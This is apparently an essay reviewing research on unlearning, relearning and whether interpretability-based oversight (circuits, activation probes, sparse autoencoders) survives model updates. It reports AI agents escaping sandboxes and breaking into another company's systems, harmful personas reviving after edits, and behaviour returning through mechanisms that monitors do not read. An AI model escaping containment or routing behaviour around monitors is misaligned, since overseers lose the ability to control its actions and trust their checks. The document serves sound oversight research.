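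They also compare the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, layer by layer. They measure how far the average activation has moved and the cosine between the directions in which the activations vary most. They also compute CKA, the similarity score that failed to reveal a missing circuit in a pruned GPT-2, and Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight. The mean PCA distance summarizes the movement of the average activation across the whole model as one number, which is 0 for the original.

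In Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters, a single unlearning request lowered accuracy on the forget set by 1 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method and learning rate, but hardly changed the model's representations. One pass of training on the forget set usually reversed most of the larger drops.

A hundred unlearning requests in a row did far more damage. The table shows results for gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set. Each cell gives the value after unlearning, then the value after relearning on the forget set.

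| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Accuracy on retained material | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |
| *Original model* | *78.9%* | *65.5%* | *0* |

All three unlearned models look ruined when judged by accuracy, but the distance, measured before any relearning, separates the two that later recovered from the one that didn't. Xu and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model has lost information or only stopped expressing it.

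Recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the information had survived, because the models had just trained on that text. Two of them ended up above their original accuracy, which suggests they learned something new. Accuracy on the retained material is more informative, because the relearning text did not include that material. It returned to within half a point of its original level, and such a short run could hardly have taught a model to read from scratch.

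The irreversible case is also ambiguous. After relearning, that model scored 2.1% on text it had just been trained on. Its ability to process or learn any text had evidently collapsed, so the experiment can't show whether particular knowledge was still in the weights.

### Erasing a logical clause

Looking at the weights would help show whether the knowledge is still there. This is hardly possible in a language model, but Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did it with two-layer networks. Each network took a list of true-or-false variables and had to answer yes if all the variables in at least one of several groups, called clauses, were true. A typical network had 16 variables in four clauses of four.

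Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge. In the first layer, "positive" neurons detect clauses and have visibly large weights for the variables in those clauses. "Negative" neurons prevent false alarms.

Kodama and colleagues erased one or two clauses from each network by three methods. The first is gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to detect the target clause more strongly, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network's weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause. They tuned each method so that the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

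They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs and counted a clause as recovered once the network detected it 80% of the time. The table gives the median recovery time for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Erased by | Retrained on target clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs (54% of runs failed) |
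| Task vector | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | All runs failed | All runs failed |

After gradient ascent or the task vector method, the clause often came back even when the retraining data never included it, because the erasure had barely disturbed its encoding. The cosine distance between these networks' weights and the original clause weights was less than 0.02, where 0 means the same direction. For the distilled networks the distance was about 1, so their weights were unrelated to the original ones.

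The 80% criterion counts only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to any input could also meet it. This is probably not the main explanation, since the same retraining did not have that effect on the distilled networks.

Kodama and colleagues consider two explanations for recovery from unrelated data. One is that the erasure is so shallow that almost any small change to the weights, even a random one, undoes it. The other is that retraining on other clauses specifically reverses the erasure, because the clauses share some of the network's features.

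To separate the two, they took each neuron's weights for the variables of one clause. Let $d_0$ be the change that erasure made to these weights and $d_f$ the change that retraining made afterwards. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

A fraction of 1 means that retraining moved the weights along exactly the same line as the erasure. With random changes, the fraction would average about 0.42 for clauses of four variables and 0.29 for clauses of eight, the smallest and largest sizes tested.

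Across 13 combinations of clause size and number, the average fraction for the target clause was between 0.97 and 1.00 after task-vector erasure and between 0.85 and 1.00 after gradient ascent. When the retraining data contained only unrelated clauses, the average was at least 0.98 for both methods. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift alone does not explain it well.

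The result counts against random drift, but it is weaker evidence that retraining reversed the erasure. The parallel fraction has no sign, so it would also be 1 if retraining had pushed the weights further in the direction of the erasure. The variables within a clause play interchangeable roles, and training probably tends to raise or lower their weights together. Any two changes of that kind are nearly parallel, whether or not one undoes the other. Clauses that nobody had tried to erase also had fractions of 0.91 or more after task-vector erasure. It would be more convincing to report a signed cosine, like the one for comparing whole-model weight changes, and the share of the erasure that retraining had undone. The evidence that the clause survived is much stronger, since its weights had hardly moved.

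### Same answers from different features

Unlearning can also change a model's representations in ways that do not show in its answers. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained from scratch without the deleted images. They proved that two models can agree on every answer and still diverge after a single training step.

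Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and a final layer turns the features into predictions. If one training step on example $x_i$ updates only the final layer, the prediction for another input $x$ changes by

$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)\,g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for $x_i$. Two models that give the same predictions have the same $g_i$. But if one of them represents $x$ and $x_i$ as more alike than the other does, the same step will change its prediction for $x$ by a different amount.

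In the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 image categories the classifiers had learned. They froze each model's features, then trained a new final layer on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones. The more a model's features differed from those of the retrained models, the more its accuracy on the forgotten images differed from theirs.

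Some unlearned models did better than the retrained ones on the forgotten images and others did worse. The better scores are consistent with the old features having survived, while the worse ones suggest that unlearning destroyed features a model could have learned without the deleted images. Dolgova and colleagues found signs of such excess damage on a separate task, classifying flowers, where features from the retrained models supported 90.3% accuracy and those from one unlearning method supported only 75.5%. Slow or incomplete relearning therefore does not necessarily mean that the erasure succeeded.

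They also edited the features directly, putting back what was missing and removing what was extra. For the method they describe in most detail, this made the models' later behaviour more like that of the retrained models, and random edits helped less. So the mismatch is probably a cause of the difference in behaviour, at least in these image models.

### Forecasting recovery

If knowledge survives inside a model, researchers might be able to predict its return before any retraining. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 published language models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. For questions that a model no longer answered with the author's name, they translated its middle and later layers into scores for each token in the vocabulary. They counted the name as still accessible if part of it was among the top ten tokens. The median was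 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the level of a model that never learned about these authors and 1 is the level of the original model.

They then retrained some of the models on a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The accessibility score predicted fairly well how quickly a model recovered, with a correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of steps needed. Its correlation with the number of extra answers that returned was weaker, at 0.35. This fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test for successful forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful.

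For individual facts, the forecast was at best slightly better than chance. The AUC for predicting which answers would return ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.56, depending on how Song and colleagues defined accessibility.

One explanation is that unlearning closes a retrieval path shared by many facts but leaves the facts in place. Retraining on facts about a few authors reopens the path, so facts about other authors come back too. The stored facts would resemble brain regions affected by diaschisis, which are intact but not working. On this account, the recovery is restoration. How far unlearning has closed the path is a property of the whole model, which would explain why the forecast works for whole models but not for individual facts.

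However, measurement error could produce the same pattern. A score for one fact is noisy, and averaging over many facts removes most of the noise, so a model's average could predict recovery even if every fact had its own path. The return of facts about authors who were absent from the retraining text is better evidence for a shared path. An even better test would be to find the supposed path, switch it off in the recovered model, and check whether the facts disappear together.

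The image-classifier study *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests for a blocked path more directly by putting the original model's features for a forgotten class back into the unlearned model. If the model then recognises the class again, its later layers can still use those features. But because the experimenter supplied the features, this result does not show that the unlearned model could still produce them itself.

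### The form of the retraining text

How much knowledge returns also depends on the retraining text, which makes it harder to infer from the recovery how much had survived. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a language model forget the full names of ten fictitious authors. They then retrained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions about different authors phrased like the forgotten questions.

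Similar phrasing mattered much more than a shared topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the forgotten authors brought back no names, even though the training text included them. Training on similarly phrased questions about other authors brought the names back after a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning had raised the loss on the stock phrase more than on the name. Retraining on the same kind of sentence restored the phrase, and the name returned with it. When they rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed names and phrases about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining on the similarly phrased questions no longer brought the names back.

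This is evidence against using the speed of recovery as a simple measure of how much the model still stores, and it means that a failed recovery may be due more to the choice of text than to the model. The forgotten names must have come from the weights, though, because the successful retraining text did not contain them.

### Evidence of lasting loss

Some unlearning seems to last. The models that Song and colleagues retrained included pairs that had undergone the same unlearning method with different settings. A separate test, which copies activations between models, indicated that one setting had erased the knowledge more deeply. With one method, retraining brought back 80% of the tested answers after shallow erasure and 2.5% after deep erasure. With another, the figures were 69.5% and zero. Because the same kind of retraining revived knowledge in some models, its failure in others is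 stronger evidence that the knowledge was lost.

Xu and colleagues report a more doubtful case. A method that changes only the most influential weights lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retained material raised it only to 46.9%. In a harsher version, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". Neither test retrained the model on any of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The unlearning also lowered accuracy on retained material by 10 to 14 points.

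Knowledge can also disappear gradually, long after the behaviour has gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules in the text they produced, but they lost the ability to interpret text that used those rules only after orders of magnitude more training.

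Luo and colleagues attribute the two losses to different kinds of weight change. While the model is learning to stop using the dropped rules, successive updates push in a consistent direction, so after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ a weight has moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Random variation between batches of training data pushes weights back and forth, and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to move a given distance is therefore

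$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behaviour take three times as long to disappear and the underlying representations nine times as long. Measurements at three learning rates fitted this prediction.

They found a similar separation in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French only began to deteriorate at around 100 steps. If they reintroduced French before that deterioration, the model recovered it immediately. Relearning was much harder afterwards, even though the model had already stopped writing French before the deterioration began. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not an unlearning method, but it shows that a behaviour can be suppressed at first and largely lost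 later.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

The best way to tell returning knowledge from fresh learning is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns faster than that model, or recovers things that the retraining text does not contain, something must have survived the unlearning.

Psychologists have long measured memory by the effort saved in relearning. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied this idea to invented facts in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each fact, one copy learned the correct answer, another learned a wrong answer, and a control copy saw the same names and possible answers but never the link between them. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones, and finally taught every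 copy the correct answers.

If $g$ is the average gain in the log-odds of the correct answer during the first few updates, the savings are

$$S = \text{average of } \left(g_{\text{learned}} - g_{\text{control}}\right).$$

Zhou found $S = 0.177$, so the early gain in the odds of the correct answer was a factor about 1.2 times as large in the copy that had once known it. The advantage appeared in all three training runs. The copy that had learned a wrong answer relearned no faster than the control, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the savings. Previously learned facts needed about 18% fewer updates than facts the model had never seen.

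The effect is modest, and the forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the copy that had learned the fact still favoured the correct answer more than the control did. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. The experiment tested ordinary forgetting in one small model, and deliberate unlearning could leave larger or smaller traces.

Recovering facts that are missing from the retraining text is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived than relearning quickly. General familiarity with a subject can speed up learning, but it can't supply an arbitrary missing fact. It can still help a model guess, since an author born in Kuwait City might well be called Al-Kuwaiti. To account for such guesses, Song and colleagues gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors, and subtracted its success rate from each unlearned model's.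 The distilled networks of Kodama and colleagues provide a similar comparison. They were slower than the other networks to learn the target clause directly, and almost never acquired it from the other clauses alone.

Faster or wider recovery shows that information survived, but a model would also recover this way if it used a new route to the same stored facts. Only a second ablation could show whether the original parts are using those facts again.

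The absence of savings is harder to interpret, because unlearning may have made the model slower to learn anything. Researchers can check this by teaching both models new facts as well. If the unlearned model also learns those more slowly, its slow relearning of the old facts is not good evidence that they were erased.

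## What does this mean for oversight that relies on known circuits?

Suppose researchers find the parts of a model that make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer then updates the model, refusals dip, and a little retraining brings them back. The refusal rate doesn't show whether what the researchers learned about those parts still holds. How much this matters depends on what the developer uses the knowledge for.

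### Four uses of circuit knowledge

The simplest use of a known circuit is to identify which parts of a model matter. For example, a developer pruning a model might spare the heads that produce its refusals. This preserves the refusals if those heads resumed their role after the last round of damage. But if other heads took over, the developer spares heads that no longer contribute to refusals and may delete the ones that do. Self-repair can cause the same mistake without any retraining, because a head with a backup looks unimportant when the developer ablates it alone.

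Developers may also want to remove a harmful mechanism. If the harmful behaviour returns after later training and they assume the old mechanism has grown back, they will probably repeat the edit that worked before, which does nothing if a new mechanism is causing the behaviour. In that case, checking only that the old parts are still inactive would wrongly suggest that the removal had lasted.

A mechanism can also survive the edit. Nadaf's weight edits left a harmful persona as easy to revive as before. When Nadaf gave the edited model a prompt that invited bad behaviour, its preference for misaligned answers rose above the threshold Nadaf had set for counting the persona as having returned. This was a single test, and it measured the probabilities of prewritten answers, not what the model would write.

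Monitoring uses knowledge of circuits while the model runs, usually through a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something, such as a harmful request, from the model's activations. After an update, the model may represent the same thing in a different direction, and the probe then only needs recalibrating. But recalibrating won't help if the behaviour now comes from a computation that bypasses the activations the probe reads, which may also happen.

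Finally, developers can use what they know about a circuit to recheck a model after an update. If they assume restoration, they will test only the old parts. A check for surviving heads would have passed even the pruned GPT-2 small that usually chose the wrong name.

### Wanted and unwanted behaviour

The consequences also depend on whether the overseer wanted the behaviour back.

| | Restored mechanism | Compensated mechanism |
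|---|---|---|
| **Wanted behaviour** | Earlier findings mostly still apply | The model passes the old tests, but its weaknesses may be new |
| **Unwanted behaviour** | It returns where the monitor looks | It may return where no monitor looks |

A monitor may need new thresholds even when a model restores its original mechanism. The name movers in Chhabra and colleagues' repaired models were stronger than the originals, so a monitor that flags unusually high activity could have raised a false alarm.

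*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model that became less harmful without regaining its ability to refuse. An earlier edit to this version of Llama 3 8B had removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals. The researchers then trained it using probes for harmfulness as the main signal, updating the probes as the model changed. The model became much less harmful, but it still rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish.

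An overseer who counted harmful answers would see a recovery, but if they monitored the refusal direction, they would probably be watching something the model hardly used. The new mechanism isn't necessarily worse, since it held up against further attempts to remove the refusal direction now that the model's safety no longer depended on refusing. But an overseer who believed that the refusals had returned would have no reason to test where reinterpretation fails, for example on requests with no innocent reading.

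If an unwanted behaviour returns, it is better for oversight that it does so through its original circuit, and there is some evidence that harmful traits often appear in the same place. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had misaligned by training them separately on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. The training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes), so a monitor built from one model might well work on another. However, none of the models had lost the trait and then regained it, so this is only indirect evidence about recovery. Training against an internal feature can also move a trait elsewhere, as in *BLOCK-EM*, although Nadaf reports that misalignment did not re-emerge in a second epoch when a whole subspace was missing throughout training.

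A simple formula shows why a monitor's past record may be misleading. Let $c$ be the share of returning harmful behaviours that use a compensated mechanism, and let $d_r$ and $d_c$ be the monitor's detection rates for restored and compensated ones. Its overall detection rate is

$$D = (1-c)\,d_r + c\,d_c.$$

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of repaired returns ($d_r$) and 20% of compensated ones ($d_c$). It then catches 83% of all returns if a tenth are compensated and 55% if half are. Tests on the original model estimate only $d_r$. Nobody appears to have measured $d_c$ or the compensated fraction, $c$, for a real safety monitor.

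### Do probes survive fine-tuning?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on monitors. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and tested them again after up to twelve kinds of update to the models. Repeating this across different layers and probe training runs gave 2,520 comparisons.

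The updates that used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 comparisons, and it never fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. The other updates used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of comparisons after ordinary LoRA and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model, and about one probe in seven became unusable.

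The results also varied a lot with what the probe was meant to detect. The table pools all the updates.

| Probe | Median AUC before update | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

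The personal-information probe started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop could make it unusable. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, which may have changed exactly what this probe reads. Duan's refusal-compliance probe, in the last row, stayed fairly accurate even after fine-tuning on refusals and safety. This is encouraging, but the probe reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt and classifies whether the request is unsafe. It could remain accurate even if the model had a completely new way of turning that information into a refusal.

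A small fall in AUC can hide a larger practical loss. The harmful-request probe's AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The second figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so the threshold allowed only one or two false alarms.

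Most of the information the probes needed had survived. In 42 comparisons, training new probes on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a cheaper repair that needs no labelled examples. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the activations of the original and updated models on prompt $i$, one looks for a matrix $A$ such that

$$A a_i' \approx a_i$$

across many unlabelled prompts. The old probe then reads $Aa'$ in place of $a'$. In a set of 216 comparisons, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111.

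That perfect record is partly due to a lenient standard, which counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. But the average results were much better than the standard required. The personal-information probe returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matching each prompt's activations to those of a different prompt made the probes worse, so the method depends on finding a real correspondence between the models.

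*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the same kind of repair in all nine cases it tested. Rotating the activations corrected about half of the drift, and correcting the rest required stretching or shearing them along 16 to 64 dimensions. The paper recommends routinely recalibrating probes when monitoring a model during training. It also warns that realignment corrects only how a probe reads the activations and does not show whether the model stores the right content.

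These experiments are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves information in a model while changing its encoding, but much weaker evidence that the mechanisms using that information survive. In the model that answered with fajitas, a newly trained probe could detect harmfulness about as well as before the training, even though the model now handled harmful requests quite differently. A probe for harmfulness can therefore work equally well before and after a substitution.

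### Do features and circuits survive?

Sparse autoencoders can also remain usable after a model changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) took autoencoders trained on two intact Gemma models and tested them on pruned versions of the same models. It measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 when an autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly.

In the one-billion-parameter model, the fraction rose only from 0.011 to 0.024 after Wanda, a pruning method that takes activations into account when choosing weights, removed half of the weights. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to 0.077, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. In the two-billion-parameter model, removing the smallest half doubled the fraction from 0.267 to 0.533. So an autoencoder may work much better after one way of removing half the weights than after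 another. A good reconstruction also doesn't establish that a feature still has the same effect on the model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning seems to change relatively few features. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7–27% of features in their models became more or less active after either good or bad fine-tuning, and a small fraction of features accounted for most of the change. This is promising for oversight that rechecks only the features that changed. But a feature that is inactive on the test text would count as unchanged even if fine-tuning had altered it, so the remaining features may not all be stable.

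There is less evidence about whole circuits. Prakash and colleagues' 72-head circuit for finding objects in boxes still worked in a fine-tuned Llama model, and Chhabra and colleagues recovered most of the IOI circuit after corrupting it. In both cases, the circuit had extra heads after fine-tuning or recovery. Both were narrow tasks that researchers had studied closely. Duan followed many probes through many routine updates, but nobody appears to have done the same for circuits.

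Circuit-finding methods are also noisy, which makes such a study harder. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined attribution graphs, which map how autoencoder features influence one another. It tested how well features from one training run could rebuild the graph from a run with a different random seed. The average score was 0.246 when each feature could be matched to only one in the other run and 0.568 when up to 32 could be combined. A recovered model's graph could therefore differ from the original model's even if the mechanism had not changed. Researchers need to know how much two graphs of the original model differ before they interpret a difference between models.

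### What laboratories and the UK institute rely on now

Laboratories mostly do not rely on detailed circuits to oversee their models today. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading laboratories, says that interpretability methods may one day replace monitoring of a model's written reasoning but are not yet good enough to do so. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) notes that one could monitor actions or activations, but that the company has so far also relied on written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a similar judgment from Google DeepMind's interpretability specialists, who said in late 2025 that most current tools do poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, such as those of agents that reason at length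 in complex environments.

Henry also describes an investigation that apparently did not examine the models' internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", none of which appeared. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

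*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the fullest assessment of where internal methods stand. It draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It reports that developers are starting to use simple linear probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental tools for auditing. It calls internal methods a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Probes are therefore the most relevant case for current practice, and the evidence about what happens after an update is also best for probes.

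UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are already weakening. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Methods that examine a model's internals become more valuable as models do more of their reasoning internally, but this doesn't make those methods more reliable.

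UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that may not last. It adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. This could happen when a network compensates for damage, since the behaviour and the old monitor may both look normal.

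### Does the mechanism matter if the behaviour is good?

One might object that a model that reliably gives harmless answers is safe however it produces them, because users are affected by what it does. Rechecking its internals also costs money that could pay for more behavioural tests, which don't depend on immature methods.

The usual reply is that different mechanisms can fail on different inputs, and no test covers every input. The best evidence for this is a few clear cases. GPT-2 small made far more mistakes on the Mary-and-John task when an extra sentence repeated Mary's name. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mix of insecure code and benign chat misbehaved mainly when the prompt contained a code template.

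Researchers discovered both of these failures by testing behaviour, but they needed to know which inputs to try. Wang and colleagues chose sentences that repeated Mary's name because they knew that the circuit discards repeated names, and Dubiński and colleagues chose the template because they knew what the training data looked like. If a recovered model uses a different mechanism, researchers who rely on their knowledge of the old one will choose the wrong tests.

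The results from the probe-trained Llama model come closer to a direct comparison. Removing the refusal direction made the original model comply with harmful requests, while the retrained model was robust to that kind of attack. However, that attack targets the model's internals, and the reply concerns inputs. The retrained models also resisted adversarial prompts better than models trained on examples of preferred answers, but they were safer on ordinary requests too, so the difference may not come from the type of mechanism.

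Differences in mechanism don't always show up in a network's behavior. The known weakness of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network stayed hidden until they ablated part of it. So there is good evidence that two mechanisms can fail differently, but hardly any on how often this happens after recovery. A convincing study would take models that recovered to the same test scores, some by restoration and some by compensation, and compare their errors on inputs that neither the retraining nor the tests covered.

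The reply is strongest where failures are rare but serious. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for giving evaluators more access to model internals when they assess threats such as deception. It considers behavioural tests alone valuable for a preliminary assessment. For an autocomplete tool, good behaviour on a broad set of tests is probably enough.

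### What a careful recheck would include

To make a recheck possible, the developer needs to save the original model, the test prompts, the monitors' scores and a record of known backup heads before the update. This requires little more than storage. Without the original model, investigators cannot make most of the comparisons that distinguish restoration from compensation, and they may end up in METR's position.

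After an update, the developer should first test the existing probes on labelled examples. This takes little compute, since each example requires only one run of the model, but monitors with strict thresholds need large test sets. If a probe is meant to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, testing it on 10,000 such prompts should produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a fifth of its value. If a probe has become less accurate, the developer can try realignment, then train a new probe if that fails.

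Duan suggests revalidating monitors by default after fine-tuning, but only spot-checking them after quantization. Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. When only 30% of the probes could be checked, choosing them with this model caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler selection methods did. Its advantage was small for a language model it had not been trained on, which limits its use for a developer releasing a new model.

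*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a similar division of effort during training. It suggests testing for general changes in behaviour every 25 to 50 steps, measuring how far representations have moved at each checkpoint, and studying attention only at selected checkpoints. It says attention patterns can suggest causes but don't prove them.

Testing the mechanism itself requires ablations in both the original and the recovered model. In GPT-2 small, searching for backups to one set of heads takes fewer than 300 ablations, each repeated over all the test prompts. Testing every pair of its 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations. A model with 4,096 heads would have about 8.4 million pairs, so for large models the developer has to start from a shortlist, such as the heads whose outputs changed most. Because the shortlist could miss a new mechanism,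 the recheck should also include inputs that would make the old mechanism fail.

The control, an undamaged copy that receives the same retraining, may require the most compute. It roughly doubles the compute needed for training, which is easily manageable for a repair with a couple of thousand examples but not for a long training run. Without the control, a developer can still find out whether the old parts produce the behaviour, but will find it harder to tell whether any changes came from the damage or the retraining.
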